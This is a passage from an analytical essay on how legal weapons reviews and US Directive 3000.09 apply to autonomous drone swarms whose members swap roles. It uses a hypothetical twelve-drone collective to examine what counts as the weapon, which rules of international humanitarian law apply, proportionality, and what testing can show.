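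The directive's testing rules use the concept of an operating state, which could help with recombination. An operating state is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status, and a state transition matrix describes how the system can move between states. If developers change a weapon after its initial operational testing, testers look for new operating states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing across the department, can order extra tests for each new or revised state. A change to the matrix may require operational tests of the whole system.

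Engineers could treat every mix of roles in the twelve-drone collective as an operating state. Including mixes with fewer drones after losses, there are 1,819 states, so a matrix of the transitions between them has 1,819 × 1,819 = 3,308,761 cells. Many of these transitions are impossible without reinforcements, since a group of three drones cannot become a group of twelve, but far too many remain to test one by one. The matrix would also not reveal the problem with drone 10, because its states show how many drones are searching but not how accurately each one locates targets. Engineers could get a smaller and more useful matrix by defining states by the quality of the target data, for example "accurate enough to strike near houses" and "not accurate enough".

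The choice of operating states also affects when the system must be tested again. The directive calls for additional tests of new or revised states, so a move between states that testers had already examined would not require any. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule more broadly, saying that any change to the system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require new testing. Taken literally, this would mean retesting the collective whenever a drone changed roles.

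Before fielding, the senior officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said that their projects' requirements did not align with the department's nonbinding principles for responsible AI. The ten projects included surveillance and planning tools, and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not show that any fielded weapon lacks monitoring.

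Staffing and funding are also constraints. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A smaller testing office would find it harder to run the many trials needed to examine emergent behavior.

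Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting paperwork would make reviews fast enough. Armed forces have good reason to retrain their software on recent battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter how the software behaves, and testing one version can take longer than producing the next. They propose placing military lawyers and operational advisers inside defense companies to give advice on request, so that review proceeds alongside development. For a collective, a lawyer could then question the bidding formula while engineers were still writing it. The proposal's weakness is that companies choose whether to take part, and a company with a doubtful design has the least reason to ask for advice.

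### The 2026 order to revise Directive 3000.09

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in defense and intelligence. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year.

The memorandum does not specify any amendment. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's wider policy. Parts of that policy are in tension, because agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable, robust and controllable. The definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. Applied strictly to a collective, this definition would require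 evidence about configurations that its designers never planned for.

The memorandum does not mention Directive 5000.01 or the law-of-war review, but it requires AI systems to comply with applicable law. It orders officials to propose, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI. It provides for a classified annex, so some of the policy may remain secret. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability for the use of AI rests with the military chain of command, not outside regulators.

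The order prompted proposals for the new text. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The chain includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to attack. This definition would make it much harder for a service to submit the search drones and the strike drones for separate review. Officials would still have to decide whether they were approving one chain or every chain the software could form.

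In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the revision's 90-day deadline left enough time to analyze how changes might increase the risks. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then restrict American access to their bases or airspace. An adversary who wanted that result would have a motive to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an attack.

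He asked for answers by June 26 to six questions about friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries, the protection of civilians and whether the department had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He did not ask about the law-of-war review. He could only anticipate what the new directive might contain, but manipulation is a plausible danger, especially for a networked group. An enemy who planted one false sighting for the relay drones to repeat could mislead the strike drones without taking control of any of them.

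The Senate Armed Services Committee, meanwhile, finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the directive's review process into law, so that the department could no longer abolish it by changing its own policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target, and a repository of failures and near misses. For a collective, such records could help investigators find out which drone supplied a target and how the software chose it. The House committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues as it does so. The Arms Control Association considered final passage of the Senate rules uncertain.

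The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Wood and Hamilton, writing on September 23, still described the senior review as it works under the 2023 text. The department may have issued a revision without releasing it, but the defense act for fiscal year 2024 would then require the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days and explain the changes. The public therefore does not know whether any revision treats recombination differently.

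## What counts as the weapon under review

Before applying any legal test to a drone that carries explosives, reviewers have to decide whether the weapon under review includes the separate drone that finds its targets. Their decision determines what evidence they need and sometimes which rules apply. For a missile, the answer is usually clear because the manufacturer delivers a single object. When software links drones in flight, what the manufacturer delivered doesn't settle which drones make up the weapon.

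### The "integral element" test

Lawyers generally consider something a weapon if armed forces can use it to carry out an attack, which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence". In practice, states review whole weapon systems. Denmark's military manual, for example, requires review of weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. The difficulty is deciding how much of the surrounding equipment belongs to the system.

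*Weapons Review Mechanisms*, a 2017 working paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland for a United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, addresses which components a weapon's review must cover. The test, as Buchan quotes it, is whether a component forms an "integral element" of the weapon. If a state acquires and installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, its reviewers must consider the sensor when they review the missile.

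This is an easy case because the sensor and the missile arrive together. Drone 2's camera, however, is on a different aircraft from drone 11's explosives, and the army may have bought the two years apart. Buchan's version of the test could still cover the camera, because under it radars, sensors and software belong to the weapon system if they are critical to enabling an attack. Drone 2's camera is plainly critical if drone 11 has no other source of targets. The answer is less clear if drone 11 has a good camera of its own, and it could change mid-mission if that camera failed.

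Buchan applies the test to Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system. Its software identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, and calculates when it can safely intercept them, given the falling debris. It then decides whether to fire and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan considers all of this one weapon system because an unbroken chain connects identifying the target with attacking it. The Protocol's definition of an attack includes defensive violence, although a contributor to the legal journal *JUSTICE* notes that one might question whether defensive tools such as Iron Dome need a review.

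The twelve drones also form an unbroken chain when drone 2 finds a target and drone 11 strikes it with no human decision in between. But Iron Dome's parts have fixed functions. Its radar never becomes an interceptor, so a reviewer who examines the chain once has seen essentially the same chain that will operate in every attack. A reviewer can use Buchan's test to establish that drones 2 and 11 belong together, but not to decide how many other pairings the approval should cover.

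Other definitions are narrower or broader. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan also quotes, limited a weapon system to the weapon and those necessary components that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Drone 2 would fall outside this definition because a camera does not directly injure anyone. The Australian Human Rights Commission's definition, which appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, includes all the equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs for "self-sufficiency". That would cover the search and relay drones, but also the operator and perhaps the mechanics. Including everything that a strike depends on would extend the review to the whole army. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that if one regards a military force as a system made up of systems, even an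 individual soldier could count as an autonomous weapon system.

### When decision-support software is a means of warfare

Equipment outside the weapon system may still need review as a means of warfare. The usual definition comes from Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces. He wrote in 2003 that means are items that are not themselves weapons but have "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns them. A mine-clearing vehicle qualifies. Parties to the Protocol would therefore have to review a search drone as either a weapon or a means of warfare, although separate reviews of the search drone and a strike drone could still fail to cover how the two work together. The classification matters more in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

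Decision-support software analyzes data and recommends actions, but leaves the decision to people. Buchan considers three such programs that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Although humans make the final targeting decisions, Buchan classifies all three as means of warfare because they help operators identify whom and what to attack. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate.

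Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes four criteria for deciding whether such an item needs review:

- its use could violate international law;
- it forms an integral part of critical decisions, such as the choice of targets;
- it interprets or filters information instead of merely displaying it;
- the armed forces intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

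Under the criterion about interpreting information, a search drone that sends plain video to an operator would probably not need review, but the same drone would if its software marked certain trucks as military. New software could therefore make an unchanged aircraft subject to review. The criterion works less well for the relay drones. A relay that only repeats sightings does not interpret anything, yet the repetition can produce a false confirmation. Reviewers would notice this only if they also examined the strike drones' confirmation rule.

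The scope of the category of means is unsettled. Klonowska quotes the Dutch and Swiss paper as saying that what the category includes besides weapons is "up for debate". Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), accept that some military AI, such as the software on a surveillance vessel, does not fit neatly into the treaty's categories. They warn that states may lose much of the value of legal reviews if they read those categories narrowly when deciding whether to hold one.

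Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, suggests adding a step that depends less on labels. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), he has reviewers identify the software functions that targeting law regulates and test each one in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. The software may perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another. The step suits a collective because some drone always has to identify the target, even if the drone doing it changes. Australia included the step in its revised review guide and planned to trial it for one to two years.

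### Four ways to review the twelve drones

Reviewing each drone separately is the simplest choice. Reviewers can inspect the explosive charge, measure the blast radius and test the camera. They can also reject a drone with a banned munition, whatever the rest of the group does. But reviewing a strike drone on its own doesn't show where it gets its targets.

Separate reviews may also underestimate harm that accumulates across the group. Homayounnejad (2018), in *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*, expects questions to arise as armed forces send more munitions into the same space. If each strike drone has a 5% chance of failing to explode and leaving a live charge on the ground, four drones that fail independently have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95^4) of leaving at least one. Separate reviews can also be too harsh, because a strike drone without a camera might look unable to tell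 a trench from a house even though it could do so with drone 2's data.

If reviewers examine each sensor-to-weapon chain instead, they will notice that drone 10 locates targets less accurately than drone 2. There are also far fewer chains than role assignments. If only drones 9 to 12 carry explosives, each can take targets from its own camera or any of the other eleven drones, which gives 4 × 12 = 48 chains. Reviewers could examine all of them, and would have less work if several drones had the same camera. Allowing a third drone to relay the data adds 4 × 11 × 10 = 440 chains, but many of these would differ only in how long the data takes to arrive.

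Reviewing each chain separately misses anything that involves several chains at once. For example, all four strike drones might attack the same truck, each using a chain that passed review, even though one charge would have destroyed it and the other three only endangered nearby houses. A reviewer who looked at one source at a time could also overlook the rule that three reports confirm a target, because it involves several sources.

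A review of the whole collective, including its coordinating software, is more complete. Reviewers would see that the bidding formula sets no minimum camera rating, and they could test whether the drones can jointly locate transmitters. They could also examine how the software decides how many drones to send. The Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022) describes a swarm whose members decide this among themselves, according to the head of Halcon, its manufacturer in the United Arab Emirates. They base the decision on the target's size, shape and category. The decision affects how much force lands near civilians, but a reviewer could not assess it by testing one drone.

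Treating the group as the weapon can change which law is relevant. Kallenborn, a consultant who specializes in drone swarms, argues that swarms could cause mass casualties and that various treaties would apply to them if they counted as weapons of mass destruction. A group of twelve small drones would hardly qualify, but the question would not arise if each drone were reviewed separately.

When reviewers assess the group as a whole, overall figures can hide a poor member. If drone 10 locates targets only to within 15 meters and the other eleven locate them to within 3, the average is 4 meters, which looks acceptable.

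Reviewers could also assess swarming as a method of warfare. Buchan puts attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones in this category, along with high-altitude bombing. He describes a method as a "structural" way of using weapons, as opposed to the specific tactics and procedures of troops on the battlefield. An army's decision to let its drones swap roles as standard practice would probably qualify, whereas drone 10's switch to searching one afternoon would not. A review of the method would cover matters such as whether commanders may send swarms over towns and whether operators must be able to recall them. It would apply however the army had acquired the drones. But a lawyer could approve swarming in general without seeing the bidding formula, and two armies could use swarms in the same way with very different software.

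The collective and its software are the best starting point for the review, because they include the rules the drones use to form chains. Reviewers would still need to inspect each munition and measure the accuracy of each type of chain, because a good average could hide a poor result such as drone 10's.

### Could a swarm escape review?

Buchan's classification suggests that if a state reviews only weapons and weapon systems, its lawyers could approve each of the twelve drones without ever assessing the group. They would regard swarming as a method, and therefore outside their task.

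American practice makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out. In 2017, the U.S. Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often also review any new method proposed for using it, although the department's policy did not specifically require this. Certain senior commanders must also have legal advisers review their plans and rules of engagement.

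These safeguards depend on lawyers having the relevant information when they review the weapon. If the army bought the search and strike drones under separate contracts, the requests for review might not mention that the drones would work together. A legal adviser who later read the plan for a swarm attack would know about the combination, but might not have the bidding formula or the test data. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers can adequately review complex AI on the battlefield, where they may lack both technical knowledge and access to experts.

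A better reply is that the group is a weapon system and so needs review even in a state that does not review methods of warfare. Buchan's reasoning about Iron Dome supports this, at least when the drones find and attack targets without a human decision between the two steps. His description of swarm attacks as a method does not contradict it, since artillery remains a weapon when a lawyer reviews a new way of using it. In the Lieber Institute post on Hunter 2-S, the law professor Hitoshi Nasu assesses the swarm as a weapon system, even though he understands that a human operator selects its targets. States negotiating over autonomous weapons have likewise drafted a definition that covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components.

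The reply is strongest for a product such as Hunter 2-S, which one company designs and sells as a swarm. It is weaker when a unit connects drones it already owns, because American reviews begin when the department acquires or modifies a weapon. A review would then begin only if someone recognized that the shared software had modified the drones or joined them into a new system. This gap is narrow, and it comes more from how armed forces buy equipment than from the legal categories. Governments keep most reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any swarm has escaped review in this way.

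### Parts bought, added or borrowed

The US Air Force plans to fly robotic wingmen alongside crewed aircraft and is keeping their software separate from the airframes. Gerald Mako explains in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) that common interfaces let one company's software run on another company's aircraft. In April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched among three companies' software during a three-hour flight. A reviewer who read only the contract for the aircraft, or for one of the software packages, would not have known everything that controlled that flight.

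Mako thinks the common interfaces can help because tests on different aircraft produce records that reviewers can trace and examine. He also warns that companies' proprietary algorithms limit what governments can inspect. Mixing drones from different companies would add a compatibility problem, even though each company's scoring formula might work well among its own drones. If two companies' drones bid for the same role and one company's software gave the same camera a higher score, its drones would win more often, even if their cameras were worse.

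Armed forces may also add commercial software after a review. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that civilian software should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. For instance, a program that divides a field among crop-spraying drones could also divide a valley among search drones. A Belgian officer quoted on an ICRC blog says his country reviews a weapon again if a modification, such as an added accessory, alters its function. By that standard, a program that let one drone supply targets to another would need review, but one that only made the operator's map easier to read would not. However, a unit can install free software, just as it can adopt a new tactic, without a contract to prompt a review.

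Coalitions can create new combinations without buying or installing anything. According to Vestner and Borgesano, a state that buys software must do its own review even if the supplying state has already reviewed it. But suppose British search drones join a Norwegian group during an operation, and a Norwegian strike drone accepts a target from a British camera. Each country has reviewed its own drones, and Norway has not acquired the British one. Article 36 might still apply because it covers the "adoption" of a new means or method, and a standing arrangement to take targets from allied drones could count as either. This reading is reasonable, but it would be hard to apply to a link that the two armies had not planned.

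The UK government (2016) says its reviews assure allies, as well as its own soldiers and public, that British weapons are lawful. It also describes a 2015 forum where fourteen states discussed how they conduct reviews. Such exchanges help allies trust one another's procedures, but Norway's reviewers would need technical facts, such as how accurately the British camera locates targets and how long its data takes to arrive. Britain might classify those figures. Norway also couldn't tell from Britain's approval of the search drone whether the drone's data was accurate enough for a Norwegian warhead.

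Allies may also have different treaty obligations. Suppose a country outside the ban on anti-personnel mines contributes a drone that can lay them, and the group's software opens bidding for the task of blocking a footpath. If the minelayer wins, a state that has renounced such mines could have ordered their use through its own software. Its reviewers would have to insist that the assignment be blocked before the operation starts, because the bidding would be over in seconds.

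## Which legal tests apply and what they ask of a changing system

Once reviewers have decided to treat the twelve drones and their software as one weapon, they must test it against the law. Under the ICRC guide by Lawand and colleagues, they start with the bans on particular weapons, then apply the general rules of IHL, and turn to the Martens clause only if no other rule covers the weapon.

The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) said an update to the 2006 guide was already on the way. The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) reported only that the ICRC had decided to start the update, partly to identify the problems that new technologies create for reviewers. The ICRC does not appear to have published a new guide by early December 2026. In late November, its web page on new weapons still offered a factsheet dated 2001.

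The ICRC sets out its current views on autonomy and learning in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon behaves, and that a state must review the weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. The ICRC offers these as interpretations of existing law, while also calling for a new treaty.

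### Bans on particular weapons

Most of these bans concern a physical feature of the weapon, such as poison or fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Recombination does not alter the explosive charge on drone 9, so a reviewer does not need to inspect it again when the drones swap roles. Recombination can also leave the result of a numerical rule unchanged. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition from its ban if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single object. If an aircraft released the drones from a container and the convention applied to them, a reviewer would count the armed drones in the container, not those that joined the group later.

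Other bans concern what a weapon does, and software can change that. Suppose engineers add a fifth role, in which a strike drone lands beside a path and explodes when someone approaches. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines bans munitions designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. A drone with this role might count as a mine, even though its hardware has not changed.

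Whether a drone complies with restrictions on its use can also depend on its links to other drones. Buchan thinks a reviewer should allow autonomous incendiary weapons to attack only structures or vehicles with no people present. If drone 12 carried an incendiary charge, it might comply while drone 2's camera could show whether a truck was empty, but not after drone 10, with its weaker camera, replaced drone 2. The reviewer would have to examine the drones' possible roles and links as well as their parts.

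### Which configurations count as normal use

The general rules apply to normal or expected use, and a state does not have to analyze every possible misuse. Suppose the enemy shoots down drone 2 and drone 10 replaces it, creating a configuration that the software allows but nobody planned or tested. The 2006 guide does not address such a case, and a lawyer could describe it as expected use, misuse or a malfunction.

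The argument for expected use is that the group is working as intended. The army expected losses when it bought the group, and the approved formula selected drone 10. If the enemy has a 10% chance of shooting down each drone, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve survive is 0.9^12, or about 28%. The group would lose at least one drone in about 72% of missions, so it would be odd to call a loss abnormal.

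The main objection to this reasoning is that it could require reviewing every configuration the software allows, however unlikely. On the same assumptions, the enemy would shoot down nine or more drones in only about one mission in six million, and a reviewer could reasonably ignore that case. But losses are seldom independent, because one ambush could destroy several drones at once. The reviewer would therefore need a realistic estimate of how likely a configuration is before ruling it out.

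A lawyer could argue that troops misused the group by letting it continue in this configuration, because the approval covered only what testers had examined. This would be persuasive if the operator ignored instructions to recall the group after it lost a search drone. If the instructions allowed the group to continue, however, nobody misused it.

The formula worked exactly as written when it picked the worst of three cameras, so the choice was not a malfunction, even though the designers wanted accurate target data. It would have been a malfunction if the specification had required a camera rating of at least 6 and the system had still chosen drone 10, with its rating of 5. Even then, reviewers would have to consider the problem, because failure rates are part of the evidence that Lawand and colleagues want them to examine.

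Expected use is the best default label for any configuration that the software allows and ordinary losses could produce. Labelling such configurations misuse or malfunction would reward an army for testing less, since it could then dismiss more of them. States may still disagree about particular cases. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes scenarios that UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, launched to explore how autonomous weapons might be used and whether they could comply with IHL. According to UNIDIR, states can use the scenarios to compare their interpretations without revealing sensitive information. A scenario in which a group of weapons loses its best sensor would show whether states agree on what counts as expected use.

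### What a reviewer can foresee

A reviewer only needs to see from the bidding formula that a drone with a poor camera can start supplying targets, not predict that drone 10 will replace drone 2 on a particular afternoon. The group's ability to locate radio transmitters is harder to foresee because nobody specified it. But an effect can be foreseeable even if nobody on the project foresaw it, and an engineer who knew what the search drones could measure and share could work this one out.

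Foreseeable effects also include those an enemy might cause. The ICRC expects users to understand how an autonomous weapon responds to deception and countermeasures. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Drone 2 might still identify the bus correctly when drone 10 would not, so a reviewer who considered only the configuration at launch could underestimate the danger.

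Good test scores alone do not make a system's behavior foreseeable. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network, a program that learns from examples, gives a particular answer. Buchan warns that if such a system distinguishes combatants from civilians and nobody can explain how, its success may be luck. He would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. The bidding formula meets this standard more easily than the drones' image-recognition software because a lawyer can read the formula and calculate the result.

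### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

A reviewer can apply the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons years before a battle because the ban concerns what the weapon can do. Drone 10 can locate a target only to within 15 meters, but drone 11 could still use that data to attack a large ammunition dump in an empty desert. One imprecise chain therefore does not make the whole group indiscriminate by nature, although using that chain against a trench beside an inhabited house might be an indiscriminate attack.

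The ICRC's two documents seem to differ on how widely a weapon must be capable of lawful use. In discussing rules that depend on context, Lawand and colleagues ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully "in certain foreseeable situations and under certain conditions". Under the stricter test in the 2026 paper, an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. If the army expected to send the drones over villages, a single normal configuration that could not attack lawfully there would make the group fail the stricter test. A reviewer could avoid that result by restricting the group to open country, but would first have to recognize the configuration as normal.

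In its 2026 paper, the ICRC is especially skeptical of complex swarms. It argues that because their behavior may be emergent, people can predict their performance only in terms of probabilities. In the ICRC's view, a commander could then hardly anticipate a swarm's effects well enough to direct or limit them, so complex swarms that use machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

This conclusion does not follow from uncertainty alone. Gunners know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but not where each one will land, and that does not make artillery unlawful. The conclusion depends on whether engineers know the range of likely outcomes and whether that range is narrow enough for the intended targets. The ICRC's argument is stronger for conditions that nobody anticipated, because engineers have no reliable probabilities for them. It applies more to learned image recognition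 than to the bidding formula.

### Why proportionality is harder to judge in advance

Whether an attack is lawful depends partly on what the attacker knows. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into dense woodland. One fires blindly after hearing a rustle, which is probably an indiscriminate attack. The other is crossing enemy territory, has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from those trees, and fires when she hears movement. Her attack is probably not indiscriminate, even if both soldiers use identical rifles. A change of sensor can similarly affect whether a strike by drone 11 is lawful, because the same strike may rest on good information from drone 2 or poor information from drone 10.

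The type of target also affects how much a reviewer can settle beforehand. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from civilian objects that become targets through their use. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while it contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage. Testers can measure how reliably drone 10 recognizes a tank, but they cannot know years in advance who will be using a particular truck.

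Assessing proportionality requires still more information about the day of the attack. Suppose tests show that a strike on the trench has a 2% chance of hitting the nearby house when it uses drone 2's data and a 20% chance when it uses drone 10's. If four people are at home and a hit would injure all of them, the expected number of injuries rises from 0.08 to 0.8. A reviewer can supply the percentages but does not know whether the family will be at home.

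The reviewer also cannot know the military advantage. The trench might hold a mortar crew shelling a river crossing, or the crew might have left the day before. IHL sets no fixed limit on civilian injuries for each kind of target, so someone has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. The commander normally makes that judgment, with current information about both. Reviewers can apply the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons more confidently before anyone has used the weapon, because the ban does not require this judgment.

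### When acceptable strikes add up

A group of drones can cause excessive harm even if each strike looks acceptable on its own. Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of four army trucks on a narrow village street. She decides that stopping it would justify one expected civilian injury and sets that as the limit for each strike. She expects a single strike because the other three strike drones have targets elsewhere. Those three then lose their sensor links, and the software reassigns them to the column.

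The first strike blocks the street and stops the column. The next three add little advantage, but each may injure another civilian. Each strike respects the limit, yet the total expected harm is four injuries. The software in effect counted the advantage of stopping the column four times, although the commander had weighed it only once. A reviewer could have spotted this danger without knowing anything about the village, because the software had a limit for each strike but none for the total.

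States disagree about when to assess strikes together. The ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target as a separate attack. Ten countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have said they assess military advantage for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as several against the radars of one air defense system, if the whole attack has defined limits. The four strikes on the column are related, but a reviewer who combines their advantages should also combine their harm. If the software had sent the drones after unrelated targets, the ICRC would require a separate judgment of each strike's advantage.

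Shared errors can also make the worst outcome more likely. Suppose each of four strikes has a 10% chance of hitting a house. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four hit it is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If all four drones rely on a single position from drone 10 and either all hit the house or all miss it, the chance that all four hit it is one in ten. The expected number of hits is 0.4 in both cases, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

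Additional Protocol I also prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. A group of drones that finds and attacks each objective individually would probably comply. But if the group's software merged several sightings into one large target and the drones spread explosives across it, the attack could break the rule even if each drone used a lawful munition.

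Repeated strikes can endanger combatants too. Soldiers who have surrendered, or who are defenseless because of wounds or sickness, are *hors de combat*, and attacking them is unlawful. The ICRC warns that swarms which target people but cannot recognize this condition could strike the same soldiers again and leave no survivors. Depending on how troops used the swarms, this could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. If drone 9 wounded a soldier and drone 10 then reported only a human shape, drone 12 might attack that soldier, whom the law now protected. A reviewer who tested only one strike by each drone would not discover this.

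### The disputed role of the Martens clause

Lawand and colleagues recommend that reviewers consider the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, when no other rule covers a weapon. They cite the International Court of Justice, which said in 1996 that the clause had proved an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology. The ICRC is firmer in its 2024 document, saying that reviewers "must" consider the clause if specific international agreements do not cover the weapon.

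On one view, the clause creates an independent duty, so a weapon could fail review for offending humanity or public conscience even if it breaks no other rule. Buchan cites two dissenting judges in the 1996 case for this position. He rejects it because he finds no support for it in state practice, and he considers the clause an aid to interpreting IHL. The United States took a similarly narrow view in 2015, telling a meeting on autonomous weapons that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

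The dispute matters greatly for whether machines may select people to kill, but less for recombination. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to the twelve drones, so the group is hardly a gap in the law. A moral objection to a machine choosing a human target would also apply to a single autonomous drone that never changed its role. Even on Buchan's narrower view, the clause could still help interpret uncertain terms. If it is unclear whether "normal use" includes an untested configuration, the principles of humanity favor including it, so that a reviewer examines it before it can harm anyone.

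### What the review tells the commander

Buchan calls the legal review a "dyadic process" because it both judges whether a state may use the weapon and informs commanders how to use it lawfully. He imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in worse conditions. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where it performs well.

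He applies the same idea to Where's Daddy?, the Israeli software that tracks people to their homes. Because attacks on homes carry an obvious risk to civilians, he proposes that the review require commanders to estimate the likely civilian harm before each attack. The review would also include a reminder for commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

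This advice is most useful if the facts behind a commander's decision remain true until the strike. A commander can check the weather before sending out the armed vehicle, but may not notice that drone 11 has switched from drone 2's data to drone 10's. Suppose she approves the strike on the trench because drone 2 can locate it to within 3 meters. The enemy then shoots down drone 2 while drone 11 is 400 meters from the trench and flying toward it at 20 meters per second. Someone would have 20 seconds to notice the new source, reconsider the danger to the house and call off the attack.

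The review can still help if she learns from it before launch how poor the data could become. She could then judge the attack using drone 10's 15-meter error, even though drone 2 was working at the time. She would sometimes reject an attack that would have been lawful with drone 2's data, but her decision would remain sound after the change. The ICRC's position favors this approach because it requires commanders to consider every possible strike before they activate an autonomous weapon, including reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

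That requirement rests on a contested view of when an attack begins. The ICRC dates each attack from when a person activates the weapon, because the weapon then selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply when soldiers lay the mine rather than when someone steps on it. The alternative view dates the attack from when the weapon selects a target. For drone 11, that could be after the switch to drone 10, when no human was making a decision.

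Advice before launch does not remove the duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. The ICRC says that technical features such as automatic deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that a weapon's speed does not excuse failing to take them. If a feasible alternative would let a person intervene in time to reduce civilian harm, the commander may have to choose it. For the strike on the trench, this could mean using a drone whose operator can watch the house until the last moment.

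The commander can compare these options only if the review gives her the right figures. If she received only the group's average error of 4 meters, she might approve the strike in good faith, even though the house, 10 meters from the trench, was within drone 10's margin of error.

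## What testing can show about combinations not yet seen

A figure such as drone 10's 15-meter error comes from tests, and a commander can rely on it only if the tests resembled her situation. A group that recombines will eventually reach a configuration that nobody has tested. Reviewers then have to decide how far results from tested configurations support conclusions about untested ones.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

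In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin (2015) says reviewers should examine the manufacturer's documents, the armed forces' plan for using the weapon, and reports of independent tests. The tests should show, among other things, how likely critical functions are to fail and whether people can foresee the consequences of a failure or a cyberattack. If the weapon depends on other systems, testers may also have to examine many scenarios in which different parts of the network stop working.

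In a live trial, testers fly real drones against mock targets. The results include the effects of wind, worn parts and poor radio reception, which a computer model may leave out, but live trials are slow, expensive and sometimes too dangerous to attempt. Simulation allows thousands of runs, including crashes, though any error in the model affects every result. A formal proof shows mathematically that software obeys a stated rule in every case its model allows, but not that the model matches the real drones. A red team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. Success proves that a weakness exists, but a more skillful enemy might find weaknesses that the team missed.

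For *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,160 simulated flights of a search-and-rescue drone, varying the commands, their timing and conditions such as wind and GPS noise. They found seven faults in how the drone changed from one mode of operation to another. The drone's developers had found only one of the seven in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, so a lawyer who saw only their test record would have missed most of the faults. The researchers then ran field tests of six of the faults on a real drone, leaving out the seventh because it involved GPS noise, which they could not easily control outdoors.

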